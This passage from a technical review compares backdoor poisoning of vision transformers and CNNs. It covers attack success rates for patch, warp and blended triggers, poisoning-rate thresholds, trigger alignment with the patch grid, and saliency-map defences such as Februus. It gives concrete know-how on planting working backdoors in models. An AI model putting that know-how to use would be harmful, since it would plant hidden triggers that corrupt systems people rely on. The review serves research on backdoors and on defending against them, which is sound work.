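ResMLP looked robust mainly because its clean features barely responded to the trigger, and it learned to respond once training could change those features. The ordering stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 42 points to 9. The two rows average over different numbers of pairs, and Subramanya and colleagues did not train a CNN from scratch in this experiment, so the experiment does not show how much the gap between ViTs and CNNs would shrink. The first row applies to someone who downloads a pre-trained network and trains only a new classifier on top, while fine-tuning or training the whole network is closer to the second.

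### Patch triggers when the whole network learns

The networks that Doan and colleagues fine-tuned on poisoned data had the following success rates with a patch trigger.

| ASR under BadNets (%) | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5 | 97.8 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| GTSRB | 96.5 | 95.6 | 91.2 | 94.3 | 94.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 98.0 | 95.8 | 88.6 | 96.2 | 96.9 |

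ViT had the highest attack success rate on every dataset, but its lead over the best CNN was only 1.1 to 1.7 points. DeiT fell below both ResNet-18 and BiT on TinyImageNet. Doan and colleagues describe patch attacks as perhaps slightly more successful on ViTs, and their data don't support a stronger claim.

Their ASR also seems to include test images that already belong to the target class. When they removed the detected poison and retrained, the remaining ASR was about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet. An accurate clean classifier would produce these rates if the test set included the target class, which is one of ten classes in CIFAR-10 and one of two hundred in TinyImageNet. Including these images has little effect on the table because the rates are so high. For example, ViT's 98.5% on CIFAR-10 would become about 98.3% without them.

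Yuan and colleagues compared the architectures on ImageNet, using white squares in the top left corner of the images as triggers. They fine-tuned the official pre-trained models for one epoch at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

| ASR (%) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel square | 91.5 | 94.1 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| 24-pixel square | 92.7 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 96.6 |
| 32-pixel square | 93.5 | 95.7 | 97.5 | 98.8 |

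The two DeiT models led by 1 to 5 points at every size, though they lose this lead when the square straddles several image patches, as the next section explains. The ResNets also lost more clean accuracy. With the 16-pixel square, ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 73.2%, while DeiT-S fell only from 79.7% to 79.2%. The comparison does not include models fine-tuned on clean images alone, so some of the ResNets' loss could come from the fine-tuning rather than the poison.

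All three comparisons therefore find a gap in the same direction for patch triggers, but its size varies widely. ViT-Base led ResNet-50 by 17 points under BadNets in the frozen-backbone experiment, while the leads in the other two were a few points at most.

The main reason is saturation. ASR cannot exceed 100%, so once an attack succeeds on nearly every image, ASR no longer distinguishes a network that learned the backdoor easily from one that barely learned it. These experiments used a lot of poisoned data. At a 10% poisoning rate, Yuan and colleagues added roughly 128,000 triggered images to a target class that had about 1,300 clean ones, so about 99% of the images with that label carried the trigger. On TinyImageNet, the same rate adds 10,000 images to a class of 500. In the frozen-backbone experiment, about a third of the images with the target label carried the trigger, except in the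 hidden-trigger attack, where none did.

At a low poisoning rate, differences in how easily the networks learn a trigger could show up as differences in ASR. At 10%, the ASRs differ by only a few points near the ceiling, and these differences could have other causes. For example, a white square hardly changes a photograph whose corner is already white, so a few failures are likely in any architecture.

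### Why the results for distributed triggers conflict

We predicted in the previous section that switching from a patch to a distributed trigger would reduce attack success on transformers relative to CNNs, because attention would have no single token to concentrate on. The table lists the relevant results.

| Experiment | ASR of transformers (%) | ASR of CNNs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Warp, frozen backbone, ImageNet (Subramanya and colleagues) | ViT-Base 41.8, CaiT 29.3 | VGG16 12.8, ResNet-18 26.0, ResNet-50 32.2 |
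| Warp, fine-tuning, TinyImageNet (Doan and colleagues) | ViT 99.99, DeiT 98.5 | VGG11 99.2, ResNet-18 99.98, BiT 99.99 |
| Blend at 2%, one epoch, ImageNet (Yuan and colleagues) | DeiT-T 21.2, DeiT-S 21.6 | ResNet-18 94.8, ResNet-50 94.7 |
| Blend at 4%, one epoch, ImageNet (Yuan and colleagues) | DeiT-T 91.5, DeiT-S 94.8 | ResNet-18 99.2, ResNet-50 99.9 |

With a frozen backbone, the warp worked poorly on every network. This is plausible because a slight warp hardly changes what a picture shows, so training on clean images is unlikely to teach a network to represent it. Whether the transformers lost ground to the CNNs, as predicted, depends on which CNN they are compared with. ViT-Base's lead over ResNet-50 fell from 17 points under BadNets to 10 under WaNet, and CaiT went from 16 points ahead of ResNet-50 to 3 behind. But ViT-Base's lead over VGG16 grew from 7 points to 29.

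*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, found similar behaviour in a VGG network. It compared three CNNs, a ResNet-18 variant, VGG19 and ConvNeXt-tiny. BadNets worked especially well on VGG19, while WaNet and two other attacks whose triggers vary from image to image generally worked worse on it than on the other two. VGG19 is the only one of the three without residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *BackdoorBench* suggests that residual connections amplify the backdoor signal as it passes through the network. If this is right, a comparison between a ViT and a VGG mixes the effect of residual connections with that of attention, because transformers have residual connections too.

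In Doan and colleagues' warp experiments, every network had an ASR of at least 98% on every dataset. DeiT had the lowest ASR on GTSRB and TinyImageNet, but by less than 2 points. Clean accuracy differed more. On TinyImageNet, ViT reached 86.5% after the BadNets attack but 77.5% after WaNet. BiT's accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 75.9%, and ResNet-18's hardly changed. The drops may come from the extra warped images that WaNet adds in its noise mode, which make the task harder without adding any poison. ViT's nine-point loss matters to an attacker because the victim is more likely to notice it.

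The most striking result is the ASR of 21% for DeiT against about 95% for the ResNets. Yuan and colleagues blended the Hello Kitty picture into the training images at a ratio of 2%, which changes a pixel by at most 5 levels out of 255, and raised the ratio to 20% at test time. The attack failed on DeiT because the model did not learn the faint pattern in one epoch. When they doubled the training ratio to 4%, the ASR rose to over 90%. DeiT therefore needed only a slightly stronger signal, and its robustness might also have disappeared with a longer training run or a higher learning rate.

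The faint blend succeeded on the ResNets but lowered their clean accuracy, from 69.1% to 58.7% for ResNet-18 and from 76.1% to 69.2% for ResNet-50. Neither DeiT model lost a full point. The ResNets may have become so sensitive to the faint pattern that they mistook some clean images for triggered ones. An attacker would care about the lost accuracy, so an ASR of 95% overstates how well the attack worked on the ResNets. At 4%, they lost only about 3 points.

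Pre-training is another possible cause. DeiT's standard recipe uses mixup, which blends pairs of training images and mixes their labels in the same proportions. A model trained this way has learned that a 2% overlay should change the label by about 2%, whereas the backdoor requires that overlay to change the label completely. The standard ResNet weights come from a simpler recipe without mixup. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to self-attention, but separating the two explanations would require testing a ResNet pre-trained with mixup or a DeiT pre-trained without it.

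Transformers are not generally resistant to blended triggers. In a smaller experiment in their supplement, Subramanya and colleagues used a similar Hello Kitty blend on five pairs of classes. Even with a frozen backbone, the blend reached an ASR of 86% on ViT-Base and 62% on ResMLP. The BadNets patch reached 69.6% on ViT-Base. They did not test a CNN.

### The poisoning rate as a threshold

The three comparisons each used a single poisoning rate or a narrow range, which is reliable only if the ASR changes gradually with the rate. A more recent experiment suggests that it can change abruptly. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of ViT on ImageNet data poisoned with BadNets, as a baseline for testing a defence. All three have 12 layers and 16-pixel patches and differ only in token dimension and number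 of heads.

| ASR without a defence (%) | ViT-Tiny | ViT-Small | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% poisoning | 0.19 | 0.15 | 97.0 |
| 10% poisoning | 97.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 |

At 1%, the attack failed completely on the two smaller models and succeeded almost completely on the largest. At 10%, the three models were indistinguishable. Someone comparing a CNN with a transformer at 1% could therefore conclude that transformers are nearly immune if they used ViT-Small, or highly vulnerable if they used ViT-Base. The 97-point difference between two sizes of the same architecture is larger than any difference between a CNN and a transformer in the other studies.

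The threshold also depends on details of the attack and the training. Zhu and colleagues modelled their attack on that of Subramanya and colleagues, who got 69% on ViT-Small at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, one twentieth of the rate at which Zhu's attack failed. The learning rate, the choice of source images, the trigger and the frozen backbone could all contribute to the difference.

Karayalçin and colleagues also found weak attacks at low poisoning rates in ready-made backdoored ViT-Base models from *BackdoorBench*, which covered several attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. At 1% poisoning, some of these models had an ASR of only 40 to 70%, and lower rates generally did not produce a working backdoor. The models are as large as the one that Zhu and colleagues attacked successfully at 1%, so size does not guarantee success either.

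*BackdoorBench* covers the right range for a fair comparison, testing four architectures, including ViT-Base, at five poisoning rates between 0.1% and 10%. But its analysis of the effect of architecture omits ViT-Base, and the four networks don't seem to have had the same pre-training. On TinyImageNet, ViT-Base has a clean accuracy of 77% and the ResNet-18 variant 58%, a gap that is hard to explain otherwise.

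Chance also matters more when little of the data is poisoned. *BackdoorBench* compared ways of choosing which images to poison in the ResNet-18 variant. Most methods gave similar results at 10% poisoning, but the choice mattered at 1%. At low rates, repeating an attack with a new random selection can therefore change its ASR considerably. Comparisons at these rates need several runs per network, but most of these studies give a single figure for each, which can be misleading.

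The effect of the poisoning rate also depends on how long the networks train. Networks usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, because a single pattern is easier to learn than a variety of objects. But in the *BackdoorBench* experiments, the network learned the BadNets poisoned images more slowly than the clean ones, although the attack eventually succeeded. The suggested reason is that random changes to the training images, such as cropping, disturb a very small patch. If an experiment stops after one epoch, one architecture might have learned the trigger while the other has not yet done so.

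Pre-training could also change the learning problem. Zhu and colleagues plotted the features of BadNets-poisoned CIFAR-10 images in two ResNet-18s. The poisoned images formed a separate cluster in the one pre-trained on ImageNet but were mixed with the clean images in the one trained from scratch. This evidence is only suggestive, because such plots compress hundreds of dimensions into two and can distort distances. But it is a reason to distrust comparisons between a pre-trained ViT and a CNN trained from scratch, which are common because ViTs do poorly without pre-training. Doan and colleagues avoided this problem by pre-training every network on the same data.

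Measuring the ASR over a range of poisoning rates and reporting the rate at which the attack starts to work on each network could solve these problems. This would show how easily each architecture learns a trigger, which a single ASR at a poisoning rate of 0.05% or 10% does not. The comparison would still require CNNs and transformers of similar size with the same pre-training, and enough repeated runs to distinguish a threshold from random variation.

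### Swin, ConvNeXt and a trigger made on a CNN

Swin, which computes attention within small windows, and ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows many design choices from transformers, lie between ViT and ResNet in design. Comparing these two with plain ViTs can show whether vulnerability depends on attention or on how locally a network processes the image.

*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) studies backdoor attacks on semantic segmentation, in which the model assigns a class to every pixel. In its tests on street scenes from a driving dataset, attacks worked about as well on Swin-T as on ConvNeXt-T. They also worked on ViT-Base and DeiT-S, but less reliably. The paper's explanation is that windowed attention and convolution both pick up a small trigger in the early layers and pass it on, while global attention mixes the trigger's signal with information from the rest of the image. If so, plain ViTs should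 be harder to backdoor with a small trigger than CNNs.

That is the same dilution argument that Shen and colleagues made for ViTs in general, and it conflicts with the patch-trigger results above, in which ViT and DeiT were slightly more vulnerable than CNNs. The two findings may still be compatible, because a segmentation model has to change its output at many pixels and needs information about the trigger at each of them, whereas a classifier needs it in only one vector. The driving scenes are also more cluttered than typical ImageNet photographs, so a small trigger has more to compete with. *Poisoning the Pixels* offers dilution as an interpretation of the success rates. Restricting a ViT's attention to small windows while changing nothing else would test it more directly.

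*IU* (2026) describes an imperceptible trigger generated with a pre-trained CNN. The trigger worked well on other CNNs but only partly on a ViT, where it reached an ASR of 75.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.62%. The paper attributes the drop to differences in how CNNs and ViTs represent images. The ViT may respond to different patterns than the CNN that produced the trigger, in which case a trigger computed on a ViT could work better on ViTs than on CNNs.

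## Experiments that change one component or move the trigger

ViTs and CNNs differ in many ways, including their training recipes, so a gap in ASR between them could have many causes. Two experiments changed much less. Subramanya and colleagues replaced only the attention layers of a small ViT, and Yuan and colleagues changed an attack only by moving its trigger, a white square, eight pixels.

### Replacing attention with a fixed matrix

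Where attention computes its weights $A_{ij}$ from the image $x$, ResMLP has a fixed matrix of learned weights $M_{ij}$. Leaving out normalisation and the split into heads, the two layers are

$$z_i' = z_i + \sum_j A_{ij}(x)\, v_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_i' = z_i + \sum_j M_{ij}\, z_j .$$

Subramanya and colleagues put the second kind of layer into ViT-Small. They kept ViT's normalisation, [CLS] token and position embeddings, none of which ResMLP has (it rescales tokens with learned constants instead of normalising them). They trained the standard and modified networks from scratch on ImageNet, apparently on clean images, and then trained only the last layer on poisoned data, as in their main comparison. The standard ViT-Small's ASR of 69.0% under BadNets supports this reading, because the same architecture reached 98.4% when they trained all of it on poisoned data.

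| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR, BadNets (%) | ASR, hidden trigger (%) | ASR, WaNet (%) | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 78.2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 27.4 | 50.9 |
| ViT-Small with fixed mixing | 72.7 | 54.4 | 37.4 | 20.4 | 37.4 |
| ResMLP, for comparison | 74.8 | 27.0 | 23.2 | 27.8 | 26.0 |

The swap lowered the ASR by 14.6 points under BadNets, 18.8 under the hidden-trigger attack and 7.0 under WaNet, again averaged over ten pairs of classes. If the standard error is about 6 points, as it was for the difference between ViT-Base and ResNet-50 under the hidden-trigger attack, the hidden-trigger drop is about three standard errors, the BadNets drop a little over two, and the WaNet drop just over one.

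The ten pairs also share the same two backbones, since each pair retrains only the last layer, so the experiment compares just two trained backbones. A second ViT-Small, trained the same way from a different random initialization, might react to the trigger more or less strongly, and nobody knows by how much.

Subramanya and colleagues suggest that the swap works because the mixing weights no longer depend on the image, so an unusual patch can't take most of the weight in the sum. The trigger's patch gets the weight $M_{ij}$ set by its position, whatever it contains. The trigger also can't easily compensate with a larger vector, because ViT's normalisation rescales every token before mixing.

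If this explanation is right, the swap should matter most for patch triggers and least for WaNet, whose distributed warp gives attention nothing to single out. WaNet's ASR did fall by the fewest percentage points, but it started low. Relative to its starting value, it fell by 26%, compared with 21% for BadNets and 33% for the hidden trigger. By that measure, fixed mixing weakened WaNet about as much as the patch triggers, which suggests that something more general than a dominant token was involved.

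One possible explanation for the robustness is that the modified network is worse at learning. It lost 5.5 points of clean accuracy, and it is much smaller. ViT-Small's tokens have 384 entries, so the four matrices in each attention layer hold $4 \times 384^2$, or about 590,000 weights, while a matrix that mixes 197 tokens holds $197^2$, or about 39,000. Over 12 layers, the swap removes about 6.6 million of the network's 22 million weights. A network with poorer features might represent everything less distinctly, including an unfamiliar patch. Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge that the network may have gained robustness by losing capacity.

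Some evidence counts against this rival account. ResMLP is more accurate than the modified ViT-Small but has a much lower ASR under both patch attacks. The three CNNs in the main comparison also range from 66.7% to 73.9% in clean accuracy, with no corresponding trend in average ASR. Lower accuracy could also raise the ASR, because a weak network gives the correct class a smaller lead for the trigger to overcome. The accuracy gap may therefore have inflated the effect of the swap or hidden part of it.

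A control with matched accuracy would separate the two accounts. One could train a narrower ViT, or stop ViT-Small's training early, so that it also reaches 72.7% accuracy, and then run the same attacks. If the ASR stayed near 51%, the fixed weights would be responsible for the drop. An ASR near 37% would mean that any ViT with that accuracy has a similarly low ASR. One could instead enlarge the modified network until it reaches 78.2% accuracy. Either control needs several training runs per architecture.

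Judging by the last row of the table, ResMLP's lack of attention explains only part of its robustness. The swap closes about a third of the 42-point gap between ViT-Small and ResMLP under BadNets, and a little over half of the gap under the hidden-trigger attack. The rest must come from what the swap left unchanged, such as the normalisation, the [CLS] token, the position embeddings and the training recipe. The gap itself seems reliable. In a BadNets variant with five source classes and one target, Subramanya and colleagues measured an ASR of 59.0% on ViT-Base and 21.4% on ResMLP.

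The WaNet column supports no conclusion about attention. ResMLP and the standard ViT-Small are practically tied, and going from ViT-Small to ViT-Base raises the ASR from 27.4% to 41.8%, twice the effect of the swap. A result on universal adversarial perturbations also suggests that fixed mixing gives little protection against patterns spread over the whole image. Like a distributed trigger, such a perturbation is one faint pattern that causes errors on many images, but the attacker computes it for a finished model without changing the training data. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) found that ViTs were more robust than CNNs to test-time attacks overall, but that MLP-Mixer, which also mixes patches without attention, was more vulnerable to universal perturbations. This may be because a fixed matrix passes the pattern on in the same way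 for every image.

Subramanya and colleagues did not repeat the swap with the whole network learning from poisoned data, a setting in which the gap between ViT-Small and ResMLP had shrunk from 42 points to 9. Fixed mixing would probably protect less there too, because the layers around the mixing matrix could learn to recognise the trigger and write a strong signal into its token. The ASR also depends on more than attention, since dropping the most influential patch tokens during training, with attention left in place, lowered ViT-Base's ASR under the hidden-trigger attack from 61.4% to 42.0%.

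### Moving a white square off the grid

Yuan and colleagues pasted a white 16×16-pixel square on training images in two experiments. In the first, the square's upper left corner was at pixel (0,0), which aligned it with DeiT's patch grid. In the second, the corner was at pixel (8,8), so the square overlapped four patches. Both experiments used a 10% poisoning rate and a single epoch of fine-tuning.

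| Network | ASR at (0,0) (%) | ASR at (8,8) (%) | Clean accuracy with trigger at (0,0) (%) | Clean accuracy with trigger at (8,8) (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 96.3 | 91.1 | 70.8 | 67.6 |
| DeiT-S | 96.3 | 94.0 | 79.2 | 78.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

The ResNets serve as the control. Moving the square also takes it away from the edge of the image, which could affect ASR for reasons unrelated to patches, but the ResNets' ASR rose by less than a point. The drops of 5.2 points for DeiT-T and 2.3 points for DeiT-S therefore have something to do with how transformers process the image, and the patch grid is the most likely cause.

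The drops of 2 and 5 points are easier to judge as increases in the failure rate, because the attack works on nearly every image either way. The share of triggered images not assigned to the target class rose from 3.7% to 8.9% for DeiT-T and from 3.7% to 6.0% for DeiT-S. The shift also removed the DeiT models' lead in attack success over the ResNets, leaving DeiT-T slightly below ResNet-18 and DeiT-S slightly below ResNet-50. Yuan and colleagues conclude that ViTs are more sensitive than CNNs to patch-wise triggers, meaning triggers that fill whole image patches. Their data support this only for squares aligned with the patch grid.

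This limits what the result means for physical attacks. Somebody who sticks a yellow square on a traffic sign doesn't control where it falls on the grid after a camera photographs the sign and software crops the picture, so the off-grid figures are closer to that situation. Training can also misalign the trigger, since randomly cropping images after pasting it moves an aligned square off the grid in most of them.

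Yuan and colleagues report one number per setting, without repeated runs or error bars. DeiT-T's 96.29% appears both in the comparison with ResNets and in a test of lower poisoning rates, but it presumably comes from one run, since two independent runs are unlikely to match to the second decimal. With 50,000 validation images, the sampling error of each ASR is only about 0.1 points, but it is unknown how much the ASR would change if they repeated the fine-tuning with a different random selection of poisoned images.

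DeiT-T's clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points when only the trigger's position changed, which raises doubts about its drop in ASR. Perhaps tokens that are one quarter white resemble ordinary bright corners, so the model confuses more clean images with triggered ones. Or the fine-tuning run at (8,8) may have gone badly, in which case part of the ASR drop is also an accident. DeiT-S's ASR fell less, but that result is easier to interpret because its clean accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. An accident is less likely given that ASR fell in both transformers and held steady in both ResNets, but three to five runs per cell would settle the question with little compute.

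With the aligned square, DeiT-T's ASR was 96.3% at 10% poisoning, 95.6% at 4%, 95.3% at 3% and 94.2% at 2%, but only 0.02% at 1%. Moving the square by eight pixels therefore lowered ASR more than cutting the poisoning rate from 10% to 2%. The collapse between 2% and 1% also shows that the alignment test used a poisoning rate far above the threshold. Only a test near the threshold would show whether an off-grid square needs more poisoning than an aligned one, for example 3% instead of 2%.

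### Why alignment might help

One explanation is that an aligned trigger gives the network the same token in nearly every poisoned image, while the tokens of an off-grid trigger vary with the photograph.

The results for larger squares fit this. A 24-pixel square at (0,0) covers one whole patch and parts of three others, and DeiT-T's ASR was 97.1%, a little higher than with the 16-pixel square. The off-grid square is the only one in the comparison that leaves no patch entirely white, and it has the lowest ASR on both DeiT models.

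A different experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows that the attack can succeed without identical tokens, at least with a stronger trigger. They adjusted a trigger's pixels to attract as much attention as possible and placed it in the middle of the first image patch. The 4 by 4 pixel trigger covered one sixteenth of that patch and the photograph filled the rest, so the token varied between images. DeiT-T's ASR was still 99.87%, against 100% for a trigger that filled the patch.

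It may therefore matter more that all of the trigger's pixels fall in one token, or that the trigger stands out. Comparing two placements of a small white square could separate these possibilities. An 8 by 8 square in the middle of an image patch covers only a quarter of the patch but falls within one token. The same square placed where four patches meet is split across four tokens. If both placements work equally well, splitting the trigger does not weaken it, and the advantage of the aligned 16-pixel square comes from filling the patch.

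In the same study, Yuan and colleagues show example attention maps for DeiT-T, averaged over all layers. With the aligned white square, attention on the trigger's patch rose markedly. The maps hardly changed with the off-grid square or the blended picture, yet the off-grid attack succeeded on 91.1% of images. A backdoor can therefore work without a visible bright spot in an averaged map, though single heads may still have concentrated on the trigger.

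Alignment with the patch grid probably mattered little in the experiments of Subramanya and colleagues, even though their 30-pixel hidden triggers appear at random positions. Along each axis, a 30-pixel span contains a complete 16-pixel cell for 15 of the 16 possible offsets, so the trigger covers at least one whole image patch about 88% of the time. The pattern inside that patch shifts with the trigger's position, so its token varies, but the patch contains no pixels from the original photograph.

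### What other parts of the transformer might do

Comparable experiments on patch size, position embeddings, windowed attention, convolutional stems and register tokens seem to be missing. The softmax calculation and the alignment result together give fairly definite predictions for some of these.

Varying the patch size is the cleanest test of whether the patch grid causes the loss of ASR. Suppose one trains three ViTs that differ only in patch size (8, 16 or 32 pixels) and repeats the move from (0,0) to (8,8). In both positions, the square fills four whole 8-pixel patches, or a quarter of a single 32-pixel patch. If the grid is the cause, only the 16-pixel model should lose ASR when the square moves, and an equal loss in the other two would rule the grid out.

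Smaller patches should not make it harder for the trigger to dominate attention, because the trigger takes up the same share of the image. A ViT with 8-pixel patches has 785 tokens, and the trigger fills four of them. Those four tokens hold half of the attention when $4e^s = 781$, or $s \approx 5.3$, the same score as with 16-pixel patches.

Position embeddings should affect where a trigger works. Without them, a backdoor trained on one image patch would have to work in every patch. With them, the model could in principle learn to respond to the trigger only in its original patch, although *PASTA* found that triggers still work in neighbouring patches. *PASTA* contrasts this with a small CNN on CIFAR-10, where shifting the trigger a few pixels broke the attack. But the study moved the trigger one pixel at a time in the CNN and 16 pixels at a time in the ViT, so it doesn't show whether a ViT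 backdoor trained on an aligned trigger still works when the trigger is out of line with the patch grid. A defender could misalign the trigger by shifting every image a few pixels before classifying it.

Some transformers begin with a convolutional stem, a few convolutional layers that turn the image into tokens. Neighbouring tokens then draw on overlapping pixels, so the grid has no sharp edges and the penalty for moving the square should be smaller. Yuan and colleagues tested their optimised trigger on three sizes of LeViT, a transformer with such a stem, and got an ASR of 100% on each. DeiT also reached 100%, so these results don't show which is easier to attack. LeViT lost 1.2 to 1.5 points of clean accuracy and DeiT at most 0.7, but the two designs differ in much more than the stem.

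The effect of windowed attention is harder to isolate. If a ViT's patches can attend only to their neighbours, the model must either keep global attention for the [CLS] token or average its final tokens, as Swin does. Averaging changes the pooling method as well as the attention. Keeping global attention for the [CLS] token avoids this second change, but a trigger could still directly influence that token, which is used for classification, in the first layer.

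Register tokens are learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image. Some recent ViTs include them because they take up attention that would otherwise collect on a few background patches. In the softmax calculation, if registers already hold 90% of the attention, the trigger needs a score about 2 units higher to get half of it. Registers might therefore increase the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs, if the backdoor depends on the [CLS] token's attention to the trigger. Training on poisoned data could easily close this gap, so any benefit would most likely appear at low poisoning rates or with a frozen backbone.

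## Whether saliency maps find the trigger, and blocking what they find

A saliency map is a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a prediction. If a model labels a mountain bike as an iPod only because the picture contains a trigger, a good saliency map for "iPod" should be hottest over the trigger. A defender could use region blocking, which covers the hottest region of every incoming image and classifies the image again. Subramanya and colleagues found that this defence works on transformers but not on CNNs, but they used different saliency methods for the two families, so the difference could come from the networks or from the methods.

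### Grad-CAM for convolutional networks

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method that backdoor studies usually apply to CNNs. It explains the score $y^c$ of one class $c$ using the activations $A^k_{ij}$ of the last convolutional layer, where $k$ is the channel and $(i,j)$ the position. Grad-CAM first computes how much the score would change with each activation, and averages this over the $Z$ positions to get one weight per channel:

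$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then adds up the channels with these weights and sets negative totals to zero, because only regions that raise the class's score are of interest:

$$L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The result is a coarse map with one number per position, 14 by 14 for VGG16 and 7 by 7 for ResNet-50. When the map is enlarged to the size of the image, each ResNet-50 cell is 32 pixels wide.

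In a ResNet, which averages its cells before a linear classifier, the heat in each cell is proportional to what that cell adds to the score. The map can still miss a trigger, because a cell over the bike draws on a wide area of the image and may be responding to a trigger some distance away. The trigger might also work partly by lowering the score of "mountain bike", and a map for "iPod" would not show this.

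### Gradient attention rollout for transformers

A map of the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer of a ViT is hard to interpret, because by then each patch token also contains information from other patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the information back to the input. For each layer $\ell$, they average the attention matrix over the heads to get $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ and mix it with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the part of each token that the residual connection carries forward unchanged. They then multiply the matrices of all $L$ layers:

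$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}.$$

The [CLS] row of $R$ estimates how much each input patch contributed to the final [CLS] token. The product includes indirect routes through other patches. In a two-layer model, suppose a neighbouring patch gives the trigger 40% of its attention in the first layer, and the [CLS] token gives that neighbour 30% in the second. After halving both numbers for the residual connection, this route adds $0.2 \times 0.15$, or 3%, to the trigger's share.

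Plain rollout gives the same map for "mountain bike" and "iPod". Gradient attention rollout makes the map class-specific. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads and then continues like plain rollout. Subramanya and colleagues used the code in Jacob Gildenblat's repository *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*.

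Attention weights depend only on queries and keys. *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (2023) cites several works that, for this reason, found raw attention insufficient as an explanation. The gradient with respect to $A_{ij}$ also depends on the value vector $v_j$, so a patch that gets a lot of attention still gets little heat in the saliency map if its value contributes nothing to the class score. In an extreme case reported by *LeGrad* (2025), register tokens often have high attention weights but gradients close to zero.

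The settings also affect what the map shows. Gildenblat's repository recommends taking the minimum or maximum over the heads instead of averaging them, and discarding the weakest weights in each layer, because this works better in practice. A trigger that affects only a few heads would stand out more under the maximum than under the average.

### How well the maps match the trigger

Subramanya and colleagues compared the maps on models with the hidden-trigger backdoor, a hard test because the training images never contain the trigger. They computed a map for each triggered image's predicted class and selected the 30 by 30 pixel region with the most heat. The trigger is the same size, so they scored the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two squares share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1. Squares offset by 6 pixels both horizontally and vertically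 score 0.47, and a region placed at random would average about 0.01.

| Network | IoU with the trigger | ASR (%) | IoU divided by ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.19 | 55.0 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.07 | 41.8 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.04 | 34.8 | 0.11 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 61.4 | 0.77 |
| PatchConv | 0.27 | 38.4 | 0.70 |
| CaiT | 0.66 | 81.6 | 0.81 |

The last column corrects for a possible flaw in the averages. When the attack fails and the model still answers "mountain bike", the map explains that answer and need not highlight the trigger. Subramanya and colleagues do not specify in their supplement whether the averages include such images. If they do, networks with a low ASR get a low IoU for that reason alone, and IoU does rise with ASR within each family. Dividing by the ASR gives the overlap on successful attacks, assuming that it is zero on failed ones.

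After this rough correction, the three networks with attention are close together and the best CNN has about half their overlap, so the gap between the families is probably real. PatchConv is the most informative case because its ASR is similar to ResNet-50's and it differs from ResNet-50 mainly in its single attention step. That step may change how the network uses the trigger, or it may only provide a better map, since its weights directly show how much each position contributes.

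### Network, method or attack

Subramanya and colleagues attribute the poor maps to the CNNs' architecture. To support this, they tried two other saliency methods on ResNet-18: Score-CAM, which weights the channels by class scores instead of gradients, and Full-Gradient, which produces sharper maps than Grad-CAM. With region blocking, the ASR was 42.6% using Grad-CAM, 42.2% using Score-CAM and 43.2% using Full-Gradient, compared with 41.8% without a defence. Coarse resolution is therefore unlikely to be the only problem.

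Two earlier defences suggest that architecture is not the whole explanation either, because both used Grad-CAM to find visible triggers in CNNs.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) cuts out the regions where the saliency map reaches at least 15% of its maximum. These regions often include the object as well as the trigger, so SentiNet also computes maps for other likely classes and subtracts them. It then pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images. A trigger changes the prediction for most of these images, whereas a piece of an ordinary object rarely does. Large regions can cause errors just by covering parts of the image, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's content.

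On a VGG-16 face recogniser with a square trigger, SentiNet flagged 365 of the 368 images on which the attack succeeded, and 1 of 400 clean images. It did worse on a traffic-sign detector that Gu and colleagues had backdoored with a yellow flower, flagging 85% of successful attacks and 13% of clean images. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the detector's coarser map, which has 12 by 12 cells instead of 16 by 16.

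*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019; a different Doan from the patch-processing study) removed the hot region and repainted it with a generative network trained to fill gaps in clean images. The heat threshold was set separately for each task, to remove as much as possible while lowering clean accuracy by less than 2%. The defence reduced the ASR from 100% on all four datasets to 0.25% or less. Removal without repainting lowered accuracy by up to 10%, but with repainting, accuracy on clean images fell by between 0.1 and 1.7 points.

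On Belgian traffic signs, *Februus* tested a ResNet-18 on images 224 pixels wide with a 32-pixel flower trigger. The architecture, saliency method and trigger size were the same or nearly the same as in the failed hidden-trigger test, but the defense using Grad-CAM left an ASR of 0.12% in *Februus* and 42.6% in the hidden-trigger test. The main difference is the attack. *Februus* used a visible trigger, a 10% poisoning rate and an attacker who controlled training, so the network could learn a very strong response to the flower. The hidden-trigger networks had frozen backbones, so they could not learn such a strong response to their trigger.

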